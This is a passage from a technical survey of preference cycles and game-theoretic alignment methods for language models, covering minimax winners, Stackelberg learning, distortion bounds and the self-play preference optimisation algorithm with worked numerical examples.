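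Near-ties are another source of cycles. Reversing the order changed JEV's verdict in 37% of pairs when its probability for the chosen response was below 0.5, but in 1.4% when it was between 0.70 and 0.85, and in none of the 12,103 pairs above 0.95. If a cycle depends on an uncertain verdict, the responses involved are probably close in quality, and the policy loses little by choosing the wrong one.

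Gupta and Kumar emphasise a larger figure, the 33% to 67% of documents that had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality it assessed. But eight summaries form 56 sets of three, so many documents can contain a cycle even if few sets do. They asked the judge about each pair three times, so the two orders could not be used equally often, and position bias may have contributed to the cycles. Removing the cycles by reversing a few verdicts did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones.

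*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the set-up closest to RLHF. It sampled several responses to each of 100 prompts from one model, as self-play does. The judge, Qwen3-14B, compared every pair in both orders, and the study averaged five queries to reduce noise. Cycles were still frequent once there were enough responses per prompt, partly because the number of possible cycles grows much faster than the number of responses. Having the judge assess each checklist item separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the cycles but did not eliminate them.

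Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single score could explain such inconsistencies. They questioned seven open-weight models about 50 items in each of four tasks, repeating every comparison with different wordings and in both orders. The inconsistencies were too large for a single score with independent noise, even with the wording and order held fixed. Their test checks whether A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. This condition is stricter than the absence of cycles, so the test doesn't measure how often preferences cycle. The earlier example of 73%, 73% and 60% would fail the test despite having a clear order.

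The researchers propose that a language model contains several consistent rankings and draws on different ones for different answers, as Regenwetter and colleagues suggest people do. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single one. The researchers link these rankings to the different values of the people whose text and feedback shaped the model. But the mixtures also appeared in factual tasks. Describing OLMo 3 7B's choices about which of two US cities had more people took the equivalent of nearly five rankings. Only one ranking by population is correct, so at least some of them must reflect mistakes rather than values.

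### What preference datasets can reveal

An ordinary preference dataset has one comparison per prompt. Two responses cannot form a cycle, so the dataset always looks consistent with a score. Adding more prompts doesn't change this, because each comes with its own pair. Three responses to the same prompt can't reveal a cycle either if one of the three pairs is never compared. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows that when preferences among three responses do form a cycle, the missing pair determines which response gets the highest fitted score.

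Some datasets, such as UltraFeedback, have more responses per prompt but a separate rating for each response. GPT-4 rated four responses to each of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts, according to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026). When developers average each response's ratings and turn the averages into pairs, the resulting preferences cannot contain a cycle, because each response has a single score. One labeler's ranking of all the responses to a prompt cannot contain a cycle either.

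To find real cycles, researchers would need many independent raters to compare at least three responses to the same prompt, with every pair shown in both orders. If 67% of people prefer one response to another, it takes about 70 ratings to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the 5% significance level. Three responses form three pairs, so a single prompt requires more than 200 ratings. Recording who gave each rating would show whether a cycle came from inconsistent raters or from consistent raters who disagree. *ELSPR* (2025) treats cycles as flaws to remove from judges' training data, which makes sense for errors but could erase a real disagreement.

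### How much there is to gain

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a policy loses by following a single score. Suppose 8.5% of prompts have a cycle, the highest rate for GPT-4-Turbo. Suppose also that the strongest rival beats the policy 65% of the time on those prompts, as can happen with the groups of 40%, 35% and 25% in the previous section, and 50% of the time on the others. The rival then wins 51.3% of the time overall, so a minimax policy could gain at most 1.3 percentage points over the score-based one. If half of all prompts had cycles, but the responses were so nearly tied that the strongest rival won only 55% of the time on them, the limit would be 2.5 points. The gain could be larger if cycles were both frequent and strong, but none of the counts above shows that they are.

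Some cycles don't affect what a minimax policy chooses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others, so a minimax policy chooses it.

A minimax policy can also do better than a reward-based one when there is no cycle. In another of their examples, two of five labelers rank three responses A > B > C and the other three rank them C > A > B. C beats both A and B by 60% to 40%, so the majority preferences have a clear order, C > A > B. But A has the higher average win rate, 70% against 60% for C, because everyone prefers it to B. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison therefore ranks A first, and a policy that maximizes this reward picks A, which loses to C 60% of the time. So if a minimax method outperforms reward-based training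 in an experiment, that is not by itself evidence that the preferences were cyclic.

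## The minimax winner as a training target

The minimax winner, the policy that no rival beats more than half the time, comes from a game in which two players each choose a policy, p and q, without seeing the other's choice. Each policy produces a response, and a rater compares the two. The first player's payoff is the average margin

M(p, q) = Σ p(y) q(y') M(y, y')

and the second player's payoff is −M(p, q), so one player's gain is always the other's loss. The minimax winner is the policy p whose worst-case payoff is highest:

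max over p of [ min over q of M(p, q) ]

Win rates would work as well as margins because, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) points out, multiplying every payoff by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the equilibrium.

The worst case for p can be checked one response at a time. A rival that mixes several responses has a win rate against p equal to the weighted average of those responses' individual win rates, so if no single response beats p more than half the time, no mixture does either.

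### Why a winner exists and its value is 50%

In a cycle, every single response loses to some other response, so a policy that always gives the same answer is never safe. Mixing solves this. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers two-player games with finitely many options in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players can randomise, committing first is no disadvantage:

max over p of [ min over q of M(p, q) ] = min over q of [ max over p of M(p, q) ]

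Call this common value v. Swapping the players changes the sign of every margin, so the game is worth −v to the second player. But both players have the same options and face the same raters, so the game must be worth the same to each. Therefore v = −v, which means v = 0. A margin of zero is a win rate of 50%, so some policy wins at least half the time against every rival. No policy can guarantee more, because a rival can copy it and tie.

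The same symmetry lets both players use one policy. If M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q, then M(q, p) ≤ 0 for every q, so neither player gains by switching away from p when the other uses it. Swamy and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy exists whenever the set of policies is compact and contains every mixture of two of its policies. A distribution over policies then reduces to a single policy that gives each response its average probability, so developers don't have to store a population of models.

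### Solving the three-option example

In the worked example, the margins are M(a, b) = 0.4, M(b, c) = 1 and M(c, a) = 1. A minimax winner with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c must at least tie with each option:

- against a: p_c − 0.4 p_b ≥ 0
- against b: 0.4 p_a − p_c ≥ 0
- against c: p_b − p_a ≥ 0

Together these give 0.4 p_b ≤ p_c ≤ 0.4 p_a ≤ 0.4 p_b. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Hence p_a = p_b and p_c = 0.4 p_a, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the only solution is (5/12, 5/12, 1/6). A Bradley–Terry fit to the same preferences led to a policy that picks b 98.5% of the time.

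The solution follows a general rule for cycles of three: each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier population, each group cares about only one pair. If the groups that prefer Y to Z, Z to X and X to Y have weights a, b and c, the minimax winner gives X, Y and Z probabilities proportional to a, b and c. The result can look odd when one group is much larger than the others. If 60% of raters care only that X beats Y and the other two groups have 20% each, Z has a probability of 60% and X only 20%.

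The proportions (a, b, c) no longer match the group sizes when each group ranks all three options. Pásztor and colleagues give the solution for the standard three-group cycle, in which each option is the second choice of one group. An option's probability is 1 minus twice the size of the group that ranks it second. With the earlier groups of 40% (A > B > C), 35% (B > C > A) and 25% (C > A > B), the minimax winner gives A a probability of 50%, B 20% and C 30%. B has the lowest probability, even though it has the highest Borda score and the highest fitted reward.

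An option can also lose probability when more raters prefer it. If the share of raters who prefer a to b rises from 70% to 90% in the worked example, the winner's probability of choosing a falls from 42% to 36%, while its probability of choosing c rises from 17% to 29%. Because b is now a weaker competitor, the policy can choose c more often, and c beats a. This is normal in games like rock, paper, scissors, but awkward in a method for following people's preferences.

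### From voting theory to language models

The idea is much older than RLHF. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) traces it to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984 on voting rules that choose a probability distribution over candidates. Voting theorists call these distributions maximal lotteries. In 2015 Dudík and colleagues called the same kind of distribution a von Neumann winner and used it for "dueling bandits", problems in which a learner repeatedly tries two options and sees only which one wins. Munos and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback, named after the game's Nash equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues chose the name minimax winner for its roots in voting theory.

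In 2016, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig gave the main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries by proving that no other rule for choosing a distribution satisfies a particular pair of consistency conditions. One condition is that if two groups of raters separately lead to the same policy, the combined group should too. Minimax winners satisfy it because pooled margins are weighted averages of each group's margins, so a policy that at least ties with every response in both groups also does so in the combined group. Swamy and colleagues note that this property is useful for developers who reuse preference datasets.

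The other condition is that replacing a response with several equivalent versions should not change how often the policy picks the other responses. This matters because language models can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose we add an exact copy of a to the worked example. The minimax winner still picks b five times in twelve and c twice in twelve, and splits the rest between the two versions of a. The Borda scores, however, become 0.40 for each version of a, 0.53 for b and 0.67 for c. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward model now ranks c first instead of b, even though the raters' preferences have not changed.

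### The 51–49 test

When a true reward exists, always giving the highest-scoring response is a minimax winner, because that response beats or ties with every other. If it beats all the others outright, this policy is the only minimax winner, because any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to it on average. The same is true of any Condorcet winner, because the argument depends only on majority preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, adds that the minimax winner is unique for almost all sets of margins, with several possible only when there are special ties.

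This property limits how much the minimax winner can do for minorities. Swamy and colleagues say that a minimax winner never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. But their example contains a cycle of three options, and the policy picks each a third of the time.

The claim fails with only two options. Suppose 51% of raters prefer x to y. The margin is 0.02 in favour of x, so x is a Condorcet winner. The minimax winner therefore always picks x, and the other 49% never get their choice. At an exact tie, every margin is zero and any mixture is a minimax winner, whether it splits evenly or always picks x. If a learned judge estimates the preference for x at 50.1% instead of 50%, the only minimax winner is to always pick x. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models for this same sensitivity to small errors.

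In this example, only the KL penalty can give the minority's choice any probability. Reward-based training without a penalty also picks x every time. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks each option half the time, it picks x about 60% of the time. The minimax winner has to mix responses only when no response beats or ties all the others, which means the majority preferences contain a cycle.

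### Average satisfaction

A different test asks how much users value the responses they get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response. Users choose between two responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(user prefers y to y') = σ( γ (u(y) − u(y')) )

The parameter γ sets how reliably a user picks the response with the higher utility. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, the letter used above for the KL penalty.) A training method uses only the comparisons. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio, across user populations, of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the achievable average utility.

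Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons show too little about how much people care. Suppose γ = 5, and 70% of users get a utility of 0.2 from x and 0 from y. The other 30% get 1 from y and 0 from x. Users in the larger group barely care, so they choose x only 73% of the time, while users in the smaller group choose y more than 99% of the time. Overall, x wins 51.4% of comparisons. The minimax winner therefore always gives x, for an average utility of 0.14, although always giving y would yield 0.30. Reward-based training without a penalty has the same result.

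Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

and that the minimax winner achieves this limit. At γ = 5, the limit is about 2.5, so users get at least 39% of the best achievable average. For large γ, the limit is close to γ/2. Reward-based RLHF has a distortion of at least about γ, roughly twice as high, and the researchers' upper bound for it grows with γ².

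The gap widens when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. If both players are under this restriction, the minimax approach keeps its guarantee for any reference policy and any KL limit. The distortion of RLHF, however, can grow exponentially with γ, and it can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed γ if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

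These results are the best theoretical argument for the minimax winner that does not depend on individuals having cyclic preferences. But they concern the worst-case population, and RLHF can do better on others. In the earlier example of five labelers, two rank the responses A > B > C and three rank them C > A > B. The fitted reward is highest for A, but the minimax winner is C because it is the majority's favourite. If a labeler's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, A has an average utility of 0.7 and C only 0.6. A's average is higher because nobody ranks it last, which the minimax criterion does not take into account.

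### Changing the payoff

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the margin as the payoff with a function Ψ of the preference probability and work out which choices of Ψ preserve useful properties. They assume that no two different responses tie exactly.

For the game to select a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, Ψ only has to treat losing a majority as worse than a tie and winning one as no worse than a tie:

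Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) when t > 1/2

A judge can badly misestimate the sizes of majorities and still lead to the right policy, provided it gets every majority winner right. Shi and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness. This robustness doesn't help much with near-ties such as 51–49, where a judge is most likely to pick the wrong side.

A stronger requirement is Smith consistency. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. It contains just the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise contains a cycle. A Smith-consistent method never gives a response from outside the set. For a continuous Ψ, this also requires gains and losses to balance:

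Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2)

The ordinary margin and the log-odds both meet this condition and keep the policy within the Smith set, but they can lead to different mixtures. In the worked example, with 99% in place of the two unanimous preferences, the equilibrium picks c 17% of the time with margins as payoffs and 8% of the time with log-odds. If only the winner of each majority counts, it picks each option a third of the time. Smith consistency therefore doesn't determine how often a policy should give each response within a cycle.

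Smith consistency also rules out proportional representation in simple cases. A policy that matched the preferences in the 51–49 example would pick x 51% of the time and y 49%, but any Smith-consistent game produces a policy that always picks x. More generally, Shi and colleagues show that no smooth payoff that depends only on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target of this kind, even when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Changing the payoff in the same game is therefore not enough for developers who want a policy to reflect the spread of opinion.

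### Several answers per prompt

The minimax guarantee covers one response at a time. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider a model that produces k responses, from which the user picks a favourite. They ask how often that favourite is at least as good as a single response from a rival model.

The minimax winner can gain almost nothing from the extra responses. In the 51–49 example, all k of its responses are x. A rival that always gives y still satisfies the 49% better, so the win rate stays at 51% however large k is. A policy that picks x and y equally often would include both x and y among five responses 94% of the time. Cai and Zheng prove that for any small ε, there are populations where the minimax winner's win rate is at most 1/2 + ε for every k.

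Their alternative is a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one response and wins if a random user prefers it to all the others. If everyone uses the same policy, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At an equilibrium nobody can do better by switching, so no rival beats all k responses from this policy more than 1/(k + 1) of the time. The k responses therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time, or 80% when k = 4. Cai and Zheng show that no method can guarantee more in general. With k = 1, this is the ordinary minimax game. With k = 2, the equilibrium for the 51–49 population mixes x and y almost evenly.

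The extra variety may be a disadvantage when users see fewer responses. A policy that guarantees 80% with four responses guarantees only 20% with one, whereas the minimax winner guarantees 50%. Training is also harder, because there is no general proof that self-play finds an equilibrium with more than two players. The result counts against the minimax winner mainly when users, or a model acting for them, choose among several responses. When they see only one, the minimax guarantee is still the best possible.

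### Letting one player respond

Pásztor and colleagues object to the simultaneous game itself. When preferences cycle, its solution is random, which may be undesirable where people need consistent answers. Each player also has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing. Their Stackelberg learning, named after an economic model in which one firm moves before another, makes the players take turns. A Leader gives a response y, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one, y'. Without KL penalties, the objective is

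max over π of [ min over ω of E[ P(y ≻ y') ] ], with y drawn from π and y' from ω(· | y)

where π is the Leader's policy and ω the Follower's. The Leader gains nothing from mixing, because the Follower sees the actual response before replying. It picks the response whose worst defeat is mildest. In the population with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, that is A, which still wins 40% of the time against C. The Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B.

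The Leader's answer is consistent, but most raters may prefer a different one. In the worked example the Leader picks b, because a and c each lose unanimously to another option. The fitted reward also favours b, yet 70% of raters prefer a to b. The Follower can give them a, but only by generating another response, so anyone who sees only the Leader's answer loses the minimax guarantee.

Pásztor and colleagues' other argument is about users who keep asking for alternatives. Suppose the combined preferences of three equal groups form a cycle, and a user likes A best. Independent draws from the uniform minimax winner include A 56% of the time after two attempts and 70% after three. If the Leader's first answer is also drawn uniformly and the Follower then improves on it, the figures are 67% and 100%. Drawing from the minimax winner without repeating an answer gives the same 67% and 100%. In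 this example, the gain comes from remembering what the user has already seen, which doesn't require a different equilibrium.

The Follower learned something useful in experiments. Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using a preference model fitted to human ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset. One network played both roles, and a prompt asked the Follower to improve the previous answer. They compared this method with RLOO, a reward-based reinforcement learning method, and Nash-MD-PG, which approximates a KL-penalised equilibrium of the simultaneous game. When scored with the preference model, the Leader's answers beat RLOO's 61.3% of the time but Nash-MD-PG's only 50.3% of the time, so taking turns brought no clear benefit for the initial answer.

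The Follower beat Nash-MD-PG 59.4% of the time and its own Leader 60.5%, but each of its answers required a second generation. The extra attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers asked the Nash-MD-PG model to improve its own answers, the preference model preferred the new version 49.3% of the time, and RLOO's revisions won 40.3%. When the Stackelberg Follower revised the Nash-MD-PG model's answers, its versions won 60.0% of the time. Training a model to revise answers evidently helps, but developers could add such training to a minimax policy too.

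A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. The table compares the resulting model with a DPO model trained from the same starting point. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an automated judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, and its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias towards long answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

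| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.83% | 14.26% | 67.46% |
| DPO | 33.37% | 40.15% | 75.23% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 35.04% | 25.59% | 71.71% |
| Stackelberg Follower | 44.57% | 34.47% | 61.92% |

Pásztor and colleagues emphasise the Stackelberg model's higher AlpacaEval win rates, but DPO leads before the adjustment for length. DPO also follows checkable instructions better. The Follower scores below the starting model on IFEval, perhaps because its prompt is longer. The DPO model also learned from stronger models' answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. The table doesn't include a policy trained on the simultaneous game at this scale.

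### A Markov chain of improvements

Koriyama and Liang propose a target that involves no opponent. Starting from a response x, their method draws a replacement y with probability

K(x, y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) is larger when raters prefer y to x more strongly. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each response depends only on the one before it. Whatever the starting point, the distribution of responses converges to a fixed distribution, which is the trained policy. If U is a difference between two rewards, this policy is exactly the usual RLHF solution.

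Each step multiplies the distance to the final policy by at most a constant below one. This constant is smaller, and convergence faster, when preferences are close to a difference of scores. Koriyama and Liang prove a similar result for a method that solves the KL-penalised game, but unlike the Markov chain, their method needs a step size that depends on how cyclic the preferences are, which is hard to measure.

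Their main objection to the minimax game is that it is pessimistic, because it prepares a policy for the opponent that would exploit it best, while a deployed language model faces users. The worked example supports them. The minimax winner ties with all three options, so it also ties with a reference policy that picks them equally often, and by this measure training achieves nothing. A policy that always picks b beats the same reference policy 60% of the time. Developers who want to improve on a known baseline may therefore reasonably prefer another target.

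However, a policy tuned to one baseline can lose badly to another. Always picking b loses to a 70% of the time, while no policy beats the minimax winner more than half the time. The Markov chain also lacks this guarantee. If U is the margin divided by β, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the chain moves from a to c, from c to b and from b back to a almost every time, so it spends about a third of its time on each option. A rival that always picks b beats it 60% of the time. The chain follows the direction of the cycle but is largely unaffected by the fact that the preference for a over b is weaker than the other two.

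## Self-play preference optimisation: the algorithm and its guarantees

With three options, we can solve for the minimax winner by hand. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, and we don't know the margins between them until we compare them. A training method therefore has to approach the minimax winner by sampling responses, comparing them and adjusting the policy.

### Training two policies against each other

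The earliest methods came from work on search engines, where clicks can reveal which of two rankings a user prefers but not how good either one is. Researchers treated this as a dueling-bandits problem. In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) proposed Sparring, in which two learning algorithms each pick an option. The algorithm whose option wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Sparring did very well in their experiments, but they had no proof of why.

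Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proved a guarantee for a similar method. If the first algorithm's option wins, that algorithm receives 1 and its opponent −1, and if it loses, the rewards are reversed. After m duels, the average of the first algorithm's policies is an approximate minimax winner, with an error of order

√(K ln(N/δ) / m)

where K is the number of options, N the number of candidate policies and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. The error grows only with the logarithm of N, but the algorithms keep a weight for every candidate policy, so their memory and running time grow with N itself. That is hopeless for a neural network. Two other algorithms in the paper replace the list of policies with calls to a classification routine. To get within ε of a minimax winner, they need on the order of K⁶/ε⁴ or K⁸/ε⁴ calls, which is at least ten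 billion for ten options and ε = 0.1.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) extended the approach to problems with many steps, such as controlling a robot. Its solution still involved a game or an adversary, and it left open whether ordinary single-player reinforcement learning would be enough.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that dueling methods have had little practical use because training two neural networks against each other takes a lot of memory and is unstable. The SelfSparring method, from Sui, Zhuang and colleagues' *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2017), had already used a single learner to draw all the options in a duel. But its guarantee assumes a form of consistency that rules out preference cycles, so it doesn't cover cases where the minimax winner has to be a mixture of options.

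### Why one policy is enough

The proof for SPO starts from a no-regret algorithm, an update rule whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In round t the algorithm picks a policy p_t and then learns the loss ℓ_t that each policy would have had. Its regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = Σ ℓ_t(p_t) − min over p of Σ ℓ_t(p)

where both sums run over the T rounds. The algorithm has no regret if Reg(T)/T approaches zero for any sequence of losses, including losses that depend on its own earlier choices.

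Suppose two copies of such an algorithm duel, one choosing p_t and the other q_t. Each copy's loss is the negative of its margin over its opponent. For any policy x, the two losses are

- first copy: −M(x, q_t)
- second copy: M(p_t, x), which equals −M(x, p_t) because swapping the two sides changes the sign of the margin

If both copies start from the same policy, then p_1 = q_1 and the two losses are the same function. The copies also follow the same update rule, so p_2 = q_2. The same argument applies in every later round, so the copies stay identical and developers can train a single copy against itself. If the algorithm makes random choices, the argument holds when both copies use the same random numbers.

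Swamy and colleagues then prove (Theorem 2.3) that the average policy p̄ = (p_1 + … + p_T)/T is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner. The error is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to their best alternatives. By symmetry, both could gain the same amount, so the strongest rival has a margin of at most Reg(T)/T over the average policy and wins at most 1/2 + Reg(T)/(2T) of the comparisons.

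A shorter proof does without a second player. A policy always ties with itself, so the learner's loss is zero in every round. Its regret is therefore the largest total margin that any fixed policy would have had over p_1, …, p_T, which is T times that policy's margin over their average. So if the regret per round is small, no fixed policy can beat the average by much.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees the loss of every policy in every round, but a single comparison shows only which option won. An extension handles this by drawing two options from the current policy and weighting each result by the inverse of the option's probability, so the result for an option with a probability of 10% is multiplied by ten. This makes the estimated losses correct on average, and the same learner uses the results for both the winner and the loser. The extension also gives every option a small minimum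 probability, so that none disappears from the comparisons. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors.

Human raters cannot answer a query after every update. The policy can therefore stay fixed while a batch of pairs accumulates, and the guarantee still holds as long as the batch size stays below the order of √T.

### A run on the three-option example

A standard no-regret algorithm is the multiplicative-weights update, also known as Hedge:

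π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η r_t(y))

The step size η sets how far the policy moves in each round, and r_t(y) is the average margin of y over responses from the current policy. The update has the same form as the closed-form solution of RLHF, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), with the current policy in place of the reference policy and 1/η in place of β. Unlike RLHF, SPO recalculates the reward after every step and has no lasting penalty for moving away from the original reference policy.

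In the worked example, where M(a, b) = 0.4 and M(b, c) = M(c, a) = 1, the rewards under a policy (p_a, p_b, p_c) are

- r(a) = 0.4 p_b − p_c
- r(b) = p_c − 0.4 p_a
- r(c) = p_a − p_b

From a uniform start, the rewards are −0.2, 0.2 and 0. With η = 1, the next policy is about (0.269, 0.402, 0.329), which favours b, as the fitted reward model did. The rewards are now −0.17, 0.22 and −0.13, and the third policy is (0.224, 0.493, 0.283). But as b becomes more common, a's reward rises because a beats b. By round 6, a has the highest reward, and the policy starts to move towards a. Later it moves to c, which beats a, and then back to b, which beats c.

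The table shows the rounds in which each option peaks over the first three laps. "Strongest rival" is the highest win rate any rival can achieve.

| Round | Current policy (a, b, c) | Strongest rival against it | Average so far (a, b, c) | Strongest rival against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22%, 69%, 9% | 59% | 24%, 53%, 23% | 56.7% |
| 15 | 76%, 15%, 9% | 80% | 43%, 46%, 12% | 53.3% |
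| 20 | 15%, 18%, 66% | 80% | 43%, 37%, 19% | 52.8% |
| 26 | 5%, 93%, 2% | 68% | 34%, 45%, 21% | 53.5% |
| 42 | 95%, 3%, 2% | 96% | 42%, 45%, 13% | 52.4% |
| 49 | 5%, 4%, 90% | 94% | 44%, 38%, 18% | 52.5% |
| 58 | 1%, 99%, 0% | 70% | 37%, 43%, 20% | 52.6% |
| 84 | 99%, 0%, 0% | 99% | 42%, 44%, 14% | 51.9% |
| 95 | 1%, 2%, 98% | 99% | 43%, 39%, 18% | 52.0% |

The minimax winner is (42%, 42%, 17%). The policies circle it in loops that grow wider and longer, while their average gets closer to it, though not steadily. After 100 rounds the average is (41%, 39%, 20%), and the strongest rival beats it 52.0% of the time. A rival that always picks c would have beaten the policy from round 84 more than 99% of the time.

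This behaviour is typical of the update. According to *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014), a version with infinitely small steps circles the equilibrium without settling, but its average over time converges to it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that with finite steps the policy also moves away from an equilibrium in which every option has nonzero probability. In the run above, the KL divergence of the minimax winner from the current policy rises from 0.07 in the first round to 3.05 in the hundredth.

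The step size of 1 makes the circling easy to see, but it is too large for a useful guarantee. For n options, the standard bound is

Reg(T) ≤ ln(n)/η + ηT/2

With η = 1 and 100 rounds, the bound is 51, which allows a rival to beat the average policy up to 76% of the time. The actual regret in the run is only 4.0. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) explains a similar pattern for gradient descent in games with two options per player. In those games, regret grows only as √T even with a fixed step size, so the average converges exactly. For other games, the general result for a fixed step size guarantees only an error proportional to that step size. Developers who know the number of rounds in advance can choose η = √(2 ln(n)/T). With three options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.015, and the bound limits every rival to a win rate of at most 50.7%.

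The guarantee in Theorem 2.3 covers only the average policy, not the last one. The basic guarantees of some later methods for language models, such as *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), also cover only the average. Other algorithms make the last policy converge. Swamy and colleagues point to optimistic mirror descent, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes a way to convert guarantees for the average into guarantees for the last policy.

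### A faster rate when one option is clearly best

The cycle in the preferences causes the circling. Suppose instead that x beats two other options by a margin of 0.4 each, and that those two tie. The reward of x is then 0.4 higher than theirs, whatever the current policy. With η = 1, the probability of x relative to either alternative grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, every round. After 20 rounds, each alternative has a probability of about 0.03%.

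Once the policy almost always picks x, its regret stops growing. In this example, its total regret never exceeds about 1.24. A rival that always picks x therefore beats the average policy 50.6% of the time after 100 rounds and 50.06% after 1,000. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/T rather than 1/√T.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the faster rate holds whenever one option beats all others by a margin of at least Δ and no margin among the others exceeds Δ. Their explicit bound for n options is

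(1 + 2n ln T) / (ΔT)

The result shows that a method designed for cycles can still be fast when a best option exists. However, its bound grows in proportion to the number of options, whereas the general bound grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. With 1,000 options, Δ = 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, the new bound is 4.6, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 2. The faster rate therefore matters mainly when there are few options or very many rounds, and it matters little for near-ties, where Δ is close to zero.

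### Problems with many steps

In robotics and games, the policy makes a sequence of choices, and a rater compares two complete sequences, called trajectories. Each trajectory has H steps, with |A| possible actions at each step. Listing every possible trajectory is infeasible, so the theoretical version of SPO runs a separate multiplicative-weights update at each decision point.

For each action, the algorithm calculates the expected reward of the whole trajectory if the policy takes that action now and then continues as usual. The action's advantage is this expected reward minus the average over all actions. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. The update treats each history (everything that has happened so far) as a separate decision point, because a rater's verdict on the whole trajectory can depend on early events.

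A result called the performance difference lemma connects these local updates to the whole trajectory. It expresses the difference in reward between two policies as a sum of advantages over the H steps. The regret at any one history is at most 4√(T log|A|), so the total regret is at most H times that. Theorem 2.3 doubles this and divides it by T, which makes the average policy an approximate minimax winner with an error of at most

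8H√(log|A| / T)

Halving this error takes four times as many rounds. Keeping the same guarantee for trajectories twice as long also takes four times as many.

The bound shows that the error eventually vanishes, but it is not a realistic estimate of training time. For a language model that writes 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, guaranteeing that no rival has a margin above 0.1 takes about 4.6 billion rounds. Treating each complete response as a single action reduces this to about 9 million rounds, but the algorithm would then need a weight for every possible response.

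### The practical algorithm

The version for use with neural networks replaces the exact calculations with samples:

1. Start with a policy and fill a queue with B of its trajectories.
2. Sample a new trajectory from the current policy.
3. Compare it with every trajectory in the queue and use its average margin as its reward.
4. Divide this reward by H and give every step in the trajectory an equal share.
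5. Update the policy with any reinforcement learning method.
6. Add the new trajectory to the queue, remove the oldest one, and go back to step 2.
7. When training ends, return the version of the policy that performed best on validation data.

The queue in steps 1 and 3 approximates the current policy. In theory, each update requires several fresh samples, but recent trajectories have already been generated and come from similar policies. The queue typically holds 10 to 100 of them. If a new trajectory beats seven out of ten and loses to three, its win rate is 70% and its reward is 0.4. A short queue makes the reward noisy, while a long one includes trajectories from outdated policies.

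Step 4 divides the reward equally among the steps because most reinforcement learning methods work far better with a reward at every step than with a single reward at the end. If H is 1,000, each step in the example receives 0.0004. The shares add up to the original reward, so the same policies remain optimal. Swamy and colleagues found that the change sped up learning considerably. However, a good move and a blunder in the same trajectory receive the same reward, so the learner can tell them apart only by averaging over many trajectories. The researchers also warn that many methods estimate future reward from the current state alone, which can go wrong when the reward depends on the whole history.

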